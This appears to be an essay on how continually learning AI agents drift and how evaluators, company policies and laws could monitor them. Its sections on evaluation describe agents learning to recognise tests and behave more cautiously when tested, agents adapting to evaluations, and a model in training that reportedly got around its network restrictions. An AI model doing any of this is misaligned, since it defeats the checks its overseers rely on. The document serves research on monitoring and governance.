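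However, this protects only against changes that the agent recognises as changes. It might first decide that honesty means never stating a falsehood, then that it may leave things out, and later that it may order facts to mislead. It could see each step as a clarification. The protection is also weaker when values conflict, because the agent then has no single standard for judging the change. Readable notes and reasoning would help here, since a monitor could compare the agent's latest definition of honesty with the one in the released constitution, even if each step looked harmless on its own.

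Research on tiling agents aims to prove that a self-modifying agent's goals will stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, studied agents that replace themselves with a successor only if they can prove that it will serve the same goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. It implies that if a sufficiently strong proof system could show, for every statement $P$, that $P$ is true whenever the system can prove it, the system could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent with a consistent system therefore can't use that system to show in general that everything a successor proves with it is true. In the simplest designs, the agent can trust only successors with weaker systems, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial ways around this, but their work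 assumes that someone has written the agent's goal as a precise formula. A language model's values are spread through its weights, so these proofs can't yet show that a nightly update preserves them.

### Experiments on changing values

Researchers can study these questions in current models. They could fine-tune a model to pursue two goals in separate settings, such as following instructions exactly when it writes code and preventing suffering when it gives advice. They would then give it tasks where the goals conflict, let it reason and save its conclusions, and return it to tasks that involve only one goal. A second copy would do the same tasks without the saved conclusions.

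If the first copy began questioning ordinary coding instructions and the second didn't, the developer would have reason to write a clear order of priority into the constitution before release and to stop the agent from saving its own ranking. If twenty copies reached different rankings after the same experience, the developer should also have people approve any stored note about priorities. If the copies settled each conflict separately and carried nothing over to the next, the developer could worry less about reflection and more about the incentives in the agent's work.

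A second experiment would test whether a constitution is stable. *A list of research directions in character training* proposes having a model revise a set of principles repeatedly to see whether it eventually stops changing them. Researchers could give each revised version to a fresh copy of the model, or fine-tune the model on its revisions and ask it to revise them again. This already matters in practice, because Anthropic credits several Claude models as authors of Claude's constitution.

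If very different constitutions all ended up alike, the model's existing training would matter more than the document, and the developer would have to change that training to get a different result. If each stayed close to its starting point, careful wording would be worth the effort. A constitution that kept changing after dozens of rounds would be a poor choice for an agent that can store its own conclusions.

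A model might leave every constitution unchanged because it defers to whatever text it receives. To detect this, researchers could include two contradictory principles in a constitution, or a plainly cruel one. If the model leaves these in place, the developer should not take its agreement as a sign that the principles are good.

In a related test described in the Aether post, Douglas and colleagues (2026) prompted models to adopt different identities, such as being a single running copy or being the weights themselves, and asked whether they would like to switch to another from a list. Models were more likely to keep identities that were coherent and had natural boundaries. The test didn't cover values, but constitutions may work the same way, which would favour principles that fit together over a long list of exceptions. Model size may matter too. One reader of the post doubts that results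 from a model with 7 billion weights would carry over to the largest models on a subject this conceptual, and suggests finding a clear effect in large models first, then checking whether small ones reproduce it.

The third experiment teaches a model a new fact that bears on its values. Juggins (2026) tried this in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, using an invented future report on whether language models should count as moral persons. For comparison, Juggins wrote an alternative in which the fictional Machine Cognition Consortium concluded in 2027 that they should not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged which account the model's answers fitted better, including those to open-ended questions.

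A developer needs to know both whether an agent believes a new fact and whether that belief changes how it acts. For example, an agent that came to regard other models as moral persons might refuse to delete an old checkpoint. If it refused without any prompting about ethics, the developer would have to check its values even after purely factual updates, such as a folder of research papers. If it refused only when asked to reason about the consequences, checking its stored conclusions might be enough.

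The training could distort such an experiment. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training weakens a model's general ability to tell true statements from false ones. An agent might therefore refuse to delete the checkpoint because its judgement has become worse overall. Researchers could check this by training another copy on a false fact with no moral importance, such as the discovery of a new planet, and giving it the same tasks.

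## Evaluating an agent that keeps changing

A developer who repeats character training every night still has to test whether it worked. As the agent keeps learning, even a good test result gradually stops describing it, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take.

### How a test result expires

In a post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that does well in its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and CodeBot becomes more skilled at exploiting them. Others object when it refuses a request, and because most of them are honest, it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise the formal,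 systematic questions that testers ask and respond to them more cautiously.

CodeBot could change in all these ways without anyone attacking it. After six months, the old test results would understate what it can do and overstate how reliably it refuses. Repeating the tests would correct both errors, unless CodeBot has learned to recognise tests, in which case the new results would be wrong too.

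Barez says that an evaluation of an agent that keeps changing has a half-life. The comparison suggests that results go out of date more steadily than they would for a real agent. An assistant could fix routine bugs for five months with hardly any change in what it refuses, then start refusing very different things within a week when its team takes on security work. A rule that every result expires after 90 days would be too lax for that assistant and would waste effort on retesting one that only does routine work.

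### Why testing after every update fails

Suppose evaluators give the coding assistant 300 tasks in which it could delete a database without permission, and it never does. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%,$$

so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the assistant fails at most about 1% of the time.

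If 10,000 customers each had a copy that learned separately and updated every night, repeating the test after each update would take 3 million runs a day, or 90 million in 30 days. At ten cents a run, testing for one kind of failure would cost $9 million a month. A limit of 1% is also poor protection for a database, and lowering it to 0.1% would take ten times as many runs. If 100 copies had a failure rate of 1%, about five would, by chance, get through each day's test without a failure.

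The company could instead run one test on each of 300 randomly chosen copies. If none failed, the average failure rate across all copies would probably be below 1%. This method needs few tests to detect a fault that most copies share, but it can easily miss a few copies that have gone badly wrong. Even if 50 of the 10,000 copies failed every time, the company would have a 22% chance of finding no failures.

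Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that the difficulty of evaluation depends on how many models there are, how often they update, and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. This would create 720,000 new versions a day, and testing each one 300 times would take 216 million runs a day. A single shared model that updated once a day would need only 300 runs a day. Central learning is therefore the easiest kind to test, although it can spread a fault to everyone who uses the model.

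Another problem besides cost is that an agent could learn from the tests and adapt to them without becoming safer, as Chan and Barez both warn. Evaluators can prevent this by testing a copy with its learning switched off and then deleting the copy. But if the company also uses the results to decide which updates to keep, it will still gradually select versions that do well on those questions. Using new questions each time would reduce this effect, but someone has to write them.

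Some checks that take fewer resources might still work. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an agent's answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and this remains true after the laws change. She also suggests classifiers that read a model's activations, which can perform about as well as language models that check text while using a fraction of the compute. She says in her slides that researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning and that the methods probably won't be enough.

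### Testing the path instead of each version

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study an agent's behavioural trajectory, the path of its capabilities and tendencies as it learns. They start from the agent's internal state (its conversation, notes and weights), but evaluators can't easily work with this directly because most of its numbers correspond to nothing a user would notice, and agents with different designs share no common scale for comparison. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with people, so they describe them by a few lasting traits instead of by their genes and life histories.

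The equivalent for an agent is its behavioural profile, $b_{s,t}$, which covers capabilities, such as how far ahead it can plan, and propensities, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is. The profile leaves out the particular facts the agent has stored and its tools and permissions, all of which can matter a great deal. For example, the coding assistant might be no more willing to delete files on Tuesday than on Monday, but far more dangerous because an administrator has given it access to the live database.

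Before release, evaluators would map the profiles that the agent can reach and estimate how likely it is to reach each one. After release, they would forecast how each copy's profile will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the map more useful against drift from ordinary use, because it shows how often normal work leads to a bad profile. Forecasts are more useful against attackers, because they can show that a particular series of requests is steering a copy towards harmful behaviour.

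To make the map, evaluators need a sandbox, a test environment in which copies of the agent learn over many sessions. They can write the tasks in advance, simulate users who react to the agent's work, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause each copy's learning, measure its profile, and let it continue.

As an example with invented figures, evaluators could apply this procedure to the firm's coding assistant by starting 400 copies from the released checkpoint and giving each 100 simulated working days with a different team. Some teams are careful, some are rushed, and a few are hostile. After every tenth day, the evaluators freeze the copies and run each one 300 times to measure how often it takes an irreversible step without asking. This takes 1.2 million runs in total.

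In 388 copies, the rate stays below 2%. In the other 12, it rises above 10%, and the evaluators find that most of these copies worked for teams that complained about questions in the first three weeks. The company can then change how the assistant learns from complaints and repeat the exercise before releasing anything.

The exercise also produces 3,600 records, nine for each copy. Each record contains a copy's state at one measurement, the sessions that followed, and its profile at the next measurement. A program can learn from these records to forecast a copy's profile from its state and its upcoming work. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this program a predictive monitor and want its forecasts to be calibrated, so that trouble occurs in about 20% of the copies to which it gives a 20% chance of trouble. The monitor should also indicate when a copy's changes are becoming harder to predict.

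Forty days after release, the monitor estimates a 30% chance that one customer's assistant will skip more than 5% of confirmations by day 60. The company freezes that copy, tests it 300 times and finds that it already skips 4%. The company can then look for the cause and restore an earlier version. If the monitor flagged only 1% of the 10,000 copies each day, testing those would take 30,000 runs a day, compared with 3 million for testing every copy.

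### Which parts researchers have tried

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* is a position paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues and reports no experiment with such a sandbox or monitor. The one working monitor it mentions, by Bigelow and colleagues, uses a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulates in its context. This monitor covers only learning within a single session, so it doesn't show that anyone can forecast lasting changes.

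Other groups have built parts of the sandbox. *SCLATE* (2026) runs agents through month-long scenarios in a few hours while preserving the order and timing of events. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents over several rounds with a mixture of harmless and misleading memories. Biased memory updates made the agents substantially less safe, and static defensive instructions did not protect them well enough.

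Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the learning agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Ten queries can reveal a large change, but an agent that passes all ten could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

Evaluations of language model agents could copy features of *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software. The benchmark scores each update against the starting checkpoint, counts the cases that got worse, and reports the worst stage as well as the final one. It also repeats the training with a different random seed, which helps separate the effect of lesson order from chance.

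*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) came closest to testing a monitor for weight changes. Given a model, a set of training data and a failure such as deception or flattery, its forecaster estimates the chance that fine-tuning on the data will clearly increase that failure. Its benchmark has over 5,000 of these forecasting questions from 17 models. Frontier models that simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability did little or no better than chance.

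A more structured method did better. One model inspects the data for harmful patterns, and another scores how deliberately the data encourages the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misconduct. A simple formula then combines these scores with how common the failure was in earlier training runs and how often the model to be trained already showed it. On five models stronger than those used to fit the formula, the method reached an AUROC of 0.80, which means that about 80% of the time it assigned a higher risk to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.50, and the best directly prompted model scored 0.65.

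The method was right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of case. A monitor that caught 70% of the copies heading for trouble and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would be hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 copies were heading for trouble, it would find 70 of them, miss 30, and flag 2,970 other copies by mistake. Testing every flagged copy would take over 900,000 runs a day, which is fewer than testing all 10,000 would take but far more than the 30,000 in the example above.

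Chen and colleagues also studied single rounds of fine-tuning, not long series of updates, and they measured misconduct with multiple-choice questions. When they removed suspicious examples from a real training dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually did better on those questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

### Small differences that may grow

Training a monitor in a sandbox relies on the assumption that similar copies with similar experiences will end up alike. Suppose two copies of the assistant differ only by one line in their notes and then do the same work. If each update multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates. If each update multiplies the gap by 1.1, it grows to about 117 times its original size. An evaluator who looked at a single update might barely notice the difference between these two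 cases, but could make useful long-range forecasts only in the first.

The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small gap grows. Over $K$ updates it is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{d_K}{d_0},$$

where $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $d_K$ the gap at the end. If $\lambda$ is positive and the evaluators' starting measurement is wrong by $\delta$, their forecast stays within a tolerance $\Delta$ for about

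$$\frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

updates. A factor of 1.1 gives $\lambda = 0.095$. If evaluators know the agent's position to within 0.1 points and can accept an error of 10 points, their forecast lasts 48 updates. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely adds only 24. Weather forecasts have the same difficulty, which is why better instruments can't extend them indefinitely.

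Nobody knows whether learning agents behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues find it plausible because memory systems and weight updates are complicated and non-linear, so a small change in input can have a disproportionate effect. Adding randomness doesn't rule out this behavior. Feedback from users could steady the agent or make it less predictable.

The available measurements were taken while models wrote text, not while they learned from it. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the gap between the internal activations of two nearly identical chains of reasoning shrank while the model chose the same tokens, then jumped when one token differed. The researchers could not reliably estimate the gap's overall growth rate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise describes the growth rate over generated text as unmeasured. Evaluators cannot use either result to estimate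 how quickly two assistants would grow apart over fifty nightly updates.

Two copies of an agent may behave alike even if their internal states diverge. They could word every note differently and both still ask before deleting a file. Evaluators can also sometimes predict how a group of copies will behave without being able to predict each one. For example, they might estimate what share will start skipping confirmations. That estimate would help a company decide whether to release the agent, but not identify which customer has a dangerous copy.

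### End states that tests may never reach

An attractor is a condition that a system settles into from many different starting points. An agent with several attractors can look safe in every test because all the tests lead it to the same attractor.

Suppose the coding assistant retrieves ten past cases before each risky command and does what it did in most of them. Whether it asks for confirmation or skips it, it stores that choice as another example, so either habit reinforces itself. A sandbox full of careful teams would produce only the habit of asking.

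If one realistic history in 1,000 leads an agent to develop a habit of skipping confirmation, a sandbox test of 400 histories has a 67% chance of missing it. About ten of the 10,000 copies in use would develop the habit. A copy might lose a weak habit by chance, but users who reward fast work would make it harder to lose.

An agent can have several attractors without being sensitive to small differences, and vice versa. Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for inputs that no ordinary user would produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the resulting behaviour could continue long after the attack ends.

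### What tests can and can't prove

One clear case is enough to show that either problem exists. If two almost identical copies receive the same experience and end up behaving very differently, the agent is sensitive in at least that region. If one history ends in a stable harmful habit, the agent has a harmful attractor. Because an agent's answers vary randomly, evaluators should repeat such a case before relying on it.

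Showing that neither problem exists is much harder, because the claim covers every state the agent could be in and every series of experiences it could have. Any finite set of tests leaves some of these untried, and those may include the dangerous ones. Clean results can still put an upper bound on how common a problem is. If none of 400 histories goes wrong, and they are a fair sample of real use, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.75% of real histories will go wrong. But this bound doesn't cover attackers, or new types of customers whose work wasn't in the sample.

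A developer who wants a stronger guarantee has to get it from the mathematics of how the agent learns.

### Designing agents that are easier to predict

An update rule is contractive if it always brings two copies closer together when they receive the same experience. For any two states $z$ and $z'$ and any experience $e$, the rule $U$ satisfies

$$d\big(U(z,e),U(z',e)\big) \le c\,d(z,z') \quad\text{with } c<1.$$

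With $c=0.9$, the gap between the two copies that differ by one line of notes always shrinks. Copies with the same experiences can't settle into different habits, because any difference between them fades. Copies with different experiences can still grow apart, but only to a limited extent. If they start from the same checkpoint and the difference in their experiences adds at most one point to the gap at each update, the gap stays within $1/(1-0.9)=10$ points.

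However, a strictly contractive agent would also lose useful lessons, because a lesson is a difference between a copy that has learned it and one that hasn't. With $c=0.9$, only 0.5% of that difference would remain after 50 further updates, unless the agent's work repeated the lesson. The agent would forget the warning about the firm's test suite within a few weeks. A developer could try to make only the agent's caution contractive and let technical knowledge accumulate freely, but the weights don't separate neatly into caution and technical knowledge.

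The guarantee also assumes that both copies keep getting the same experience. But users react differently to an assistant that skips confirmations than to one that asks for them, and these reactions could widen the gap faster than the update rule narrows it. A developer would have to show that the agent and its users together form a contractive system, and users' reactions are hard to model mathematically.

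A simpler measure is to let the agent accumulate experience only while forecasts remain reliable. If forecasts for the assistant stay reliable for 48 updates, the company could pause its learning after 40, test it thoroughly, and either approve it as a new starting point or return it to the released checkpoint. Unlike a gate, this limits the whole period of learning rather than a single update. It would suit short projects better than a job that requires the agent to build on a year of experience.

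A company can also pause learning as soon as forecasts begin to fail. Suppose the monitor predicts that the assistant will skip 1–3% of confirmations, and a spot check finds 8%. The company should pause even if it considers 8% tolerable, because it can no longer trust the next forecast. A pause doesn't remove what the agent has already learned, so the company may also need to roll the agent back. Customers with unusual work could trigger frequent pauses, which would tempt the company to raise the threshold for pausing.

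An agent's behavior also depends on what drives its learning. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, an agent that seeks out novelty is more sensitive to small differences but reaches states that other agents wouldn't, while an agent that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck in a bad habit. They haven't tested any of these designs, and they accept that a general-purpose learner free of both obstacles may be impossible. They also note that developers can choose not to use such designs unless a law requires them to.

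### How small a change can a test detect?

Forecasts and circuit breakers are useful only if evaluators can tell real drift from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) aims to measure how well a set of behavioural tests makes this distinction, using two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

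The tests, or probes, covered three tendencies. Thirty questions asked whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, and another thirty asked whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan used six differently worded versions of each. The other 35 questions were harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model classified the answers.

To measure false alarms, Kaplan tested every version of the models twice and compared the two sets of answers. Since the model hadn't changed between the two tests, any significant difference was a false alarm. On the questions about seeking resources, 2 of 40 comparisons gave a false alarm, which is the 5% expected by chance. That rate is good for one comparison, but a company that ran such a test on 10,000 copies every day would get about 500 false alarms daily. It would have to repeat the tests or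 require stronger evidence before acting.

The smallest drift the instrument could detect 80% of the time depended on the model and the topic. On the questions about seeking resources, it was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning switched on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so a better classifier wouldn't help much. More questions would help, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many. To detect a drift of 1 point rather than 3, Kaplan would need about 270 questions instead of 30.

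He then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. Qwen with reasoning on showed no detectable change in its resource-seeking until 90% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model drifted steadily. When 75% of the answers were harmful, it gave good answers 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid most of this change. A company that tested its agent only with reasoning on could therefore approve it, then expose the drift by shortening the reasoning to save money.

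An average can also hide drift. In a preliminary run that measured seven tendencies, the overall score didn't change beyond the noise, although resource-seeking had worsened by about 18 points. Evaluators should report each tendency separately, along with the smallest change they could have detected.

Kaplan studied one round of fine-tuning per model, not an agent that had learned for months. He also didn't test a model that hides drift on purpose, and his questions looked like test questions. His results show how precise an evaluation can be when the agent isn't trying to defeat it.

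### Losses between scheduled tests

Precise tests can still miss a problem if evaluators run them at the wrong time. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained small image classifiers on one task after another and tested them after every training step, while most researchers tested only at the end of each task. They found that a classifier often lost much of its ability on earlier tasks as soon as it began a new one, then recovered part of it before the usual test. They called this the stability gap.

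Experience replay is supposed to prevent forgetting by mixing stored examples from old tasks into the new training data. But when a new task begins, the network still answers the old examples well, so they produce almost no correction. The first updates follow the new task and damage the old knowledge. The network relearns the old examples only after this damage has made its errors on them large enough to drive updates.

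In one experiment with 20 image-sorting tasks, De Lange and colleagues recorded a network's lowest accuracy on each earlier task and averaged the results. This average was 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps, but the true figure, found by testing at every step, was 0.5%. The usual measure, average accuracy on all tasks at the end, was 32.9%. Accuracy fell more when the new task differed more from the old one.

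These were small networks that recognised images, and large language models may forget less. The finding matters most for an agent that answers users while its weights are changing. If the agent stopped refusing harmful requests for two hours every Monday morning as it adapted to a new project, a test on Sunday would miss this. An attacker who noticed the pattern could wait for those hours or cause the same lapse by giving the agent unfamiliar work. A company can avoid most of this risk by training a separate copy overnight and replacing the one in use only after training and testing are finished.

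### Monitoring the mechanisms inside a model

Barez suggests that evaluators could check how a model produces safe behaviour as well as whether it does. He compares ordinary tests to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. If engineers knew which parts of the model produce refusals, they could check after each update that those parts still work.

Monitoring a model's internal features could solve several of the problems above. Nobody can test every prompt, but if 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, a program could check all 50 after every batch of updates. It might also find damage before the model's answers changed. Kaplan's results give this some support. His readings of Qwen's activations moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew. The reading for power-seeking was about 70% of the way to its final value while the model's reasoned answers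 still looked normal.

But the readings didn't show whether a change was harmful. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, although the model's resource-seeking didn't get worse. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by harmful content. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds could give readings that differed by about 20% of the full shift. An evaluator who saw only the readings might stop a harmless update. Kaplan could interpret them because he had a matching model trained on good data, which a company won't have for every customer's copy.

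It's also unclear how much earlier such a warning would come. Nghiem and colleagues, whose published code Kaplan used, found that their internal measure detected significant drift at about the same point in training that the model's answers became measurably misaligned. The lead time may be greatest for reasoning models, since reasoning can keep the change out of their answers for longer.

The main difficulty is that, as Barez acknowledges, current methods for studying a model's internals assume the model stays the same. Researchers lack mature ways to follow a mechanism through thousands of updates. A refusal feature might still be active but no longer affect the answer, or training might move its function to other parts of the model. The check would give a false sense of safety in the first case and a false alarm in the second. Engineers would have to study the model again to find out which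 had happened, and doing that after every update could take as many resources as the tests they were trying to avoid.

For now, internal readings are better suited to deciding which copies to test than to certifying that a copy is safe. A company could take readings after every update, run behavioural tests on copies whose readings had changed unusually much, and test a random sample of the others to see what the readings had missed. The method should be easier to use with agents that learn through notes, because their weights stay the same and engineers can keep using what they already know about the model's mechanisms. Engineers would still have to check how those mechanisms respond to new notes in the context.

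## What company policies and laws can require

Evaluators can retest a learning agent only if its developer gives them access, and their results protect people only if somebody has to act on them. Company policies and laws can require both, but most of their duties begin at a particular event, or trigger, such as the release of a new model. An agent that learns every night may change a great deal without any such event. In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that a learning system has no natural boundary between versions, so nobody can say whether it becomes a new version after a million interactions or ten million. The important question about each rule is therefore whether learning in use would set off its trigger.

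### Safety reviews inside companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use the model for ordinary work, it must pass tests of its conduct and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming sessions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and checks alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour.

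This system requires a review when a model moves from one stage to the next. A coding assistant that passed its last review and then learned from its customers would stay in the external stage, so it would not trigger another review even after 365 nightly updates. OpenAI keeps monitoring models after release and could notice that the assistant had changed, but by then customers would already be using the changed version.

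OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, does not mention learning in use, but some of its provisions could still apply. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. For a model that learns, the obvious condition would be drift beyond a certain amount. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed, though the second case requires someone to notice the change first.

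Anthropic relies more on regular reporting. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and aims to have credible outsiders review them. The August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A month's delay matters much more for a model that updates every few hours than for a frozen one.

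OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) offers a more suitable trigger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A deployed agent that learns from rewards is in effect a training run that never ends, so under this rule its developer would have to renew the documentation at intervals. OpenAI is still working on the framework, which would have to state how much learning each document covers.

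### Learners that stay inside the company

A rule triggered by release would not cover every capable model. A company may keep its least restricted learner for its own researchers and never sell it. There is some evidence that companies hold strong models back. According to thezvi, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. This doesn't show that the unreleased model learns in use.

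Companies also give models the most access during internal use. At this stage, OpenAI's employees can let models reach the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure. If such a model learned a bad habit from its work, that habit could affect the code it writes for the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

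OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the delay before the order can be much longer. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. In that time, 1,000 learning agents that each saved a lesson every ten minutes would have saved 15,000 lessons. A company that runs learning agents internally should therefore connect its stop order to a rollback of what the agents have saved.

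Some company rules apply even without a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, regardless of deployment plans. This is a good trigger for an internal learner if someone tests the learner often enough to notice when it reaches that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, which could add a trigger based on how much a model has changed since its last test.

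The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers less. It applies to models that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also applies to internal models, but only for the risk that they get around oversight. An internal agent that became less honest about its mistakes might fall outside it.

Outsiders are starting to get access to internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests starting with how companies monitor internal agents, what the agents are allowed to do, and how well the models are aligned. For learning agents, assessors should also examine what the agents retain from one job to the next. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will receive checkpoints,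 training data and monitoring systems as each assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors need a series of checkpoints to measure drift, but they have access through agreements with OpenAI rather than by legal right.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes risks that emerge during development itself. The institute says it wants to help establish good practice and isn't trying to impose requirements.

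### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers systems that keep learning while in use more directly than most laws do, but its most relevant provisions apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. An office agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while a coding assistant normally would not.

Before selling such an agent, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must check that the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. This check is called a conformity assessment, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the agent's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

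Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification. A provider could write that the hiring agent will learn each employer's job titles and preferred report format, and that the gap between the shares of men and women it recommends will stay below two percentage points. Learning within those limits would not require a new assessment. If the gap grew to six points, or the agent began deciding whom to dismiss, the exception would no longer apply.

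Annex IV requires a detailed plan, but a provider might be tempted to write only that the agent "adapts to each employer's preferences", which could describe almost any change. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the plan before sale, though a market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation later.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the agent recommends mostly graduates of one university. Managers interview them and hire some, and the agent then learns that graduates of this university get hired. It gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The Act doesn't specify a method, but the provider could reduce this effect by having the agent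 recommend some applicants at random or by leaving certain decisions out of its training data.

Under Article 25, a customer, such as an employer, that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. That makes sense if the employer deliberately retrains the agent, but it is harder to justify if the agent changed because busy managers kept accepting its first three suggestions.

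Nobody has yet had to apply these provisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work, and stricter ones for the most capable of these. A company that modifies somebody else's model may become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this: the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

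A private learner would almost never meet this test. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a customer's copy would have to learn from 5 trillion, which would take about 13,700 years at a million tokens a day. Yet Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can break a model's safety training, so the amount of compute is a poor indicator of whether a modified model is still safe.

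If a million customers each contributed a million tokens a day to one shared model, the total would reach 5 trillion in five days. But the original developer would be doing the training, and the Commission treats a provider's further development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. The developer would keep its existing duties, including keeping its documentation up to date, but would not become the provider of a new model.

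The more useful rules are in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires a risk report for each of the most capable models. According to OpenAI's framework, its duties under the Code include updating a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

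Nightly learning could count as further training, which is an existing trigger. However, OpenAI will not consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's *capabilities* have not materially changed since the last one. An assistant that stops asking before it deletes files still has the same capabilities. The broader condition about undermined reasons could still require an update, but only if OpenAI notices the change. As with a gate on updates, the developer should compare the model with its first report as well as its last.

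### American state laws

Company policies have shaped the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. A gap in these policies can therefore carry over into law, and a company that adds a sensible rule on continual learning may influence later legislation.

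California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not set a measure of substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report. A company could therefore set a precise trigger for learning agents, such as a rise of two percentage points in the rate of harmful answers, without waiting for legislators, though it could also leave the trigger vague.

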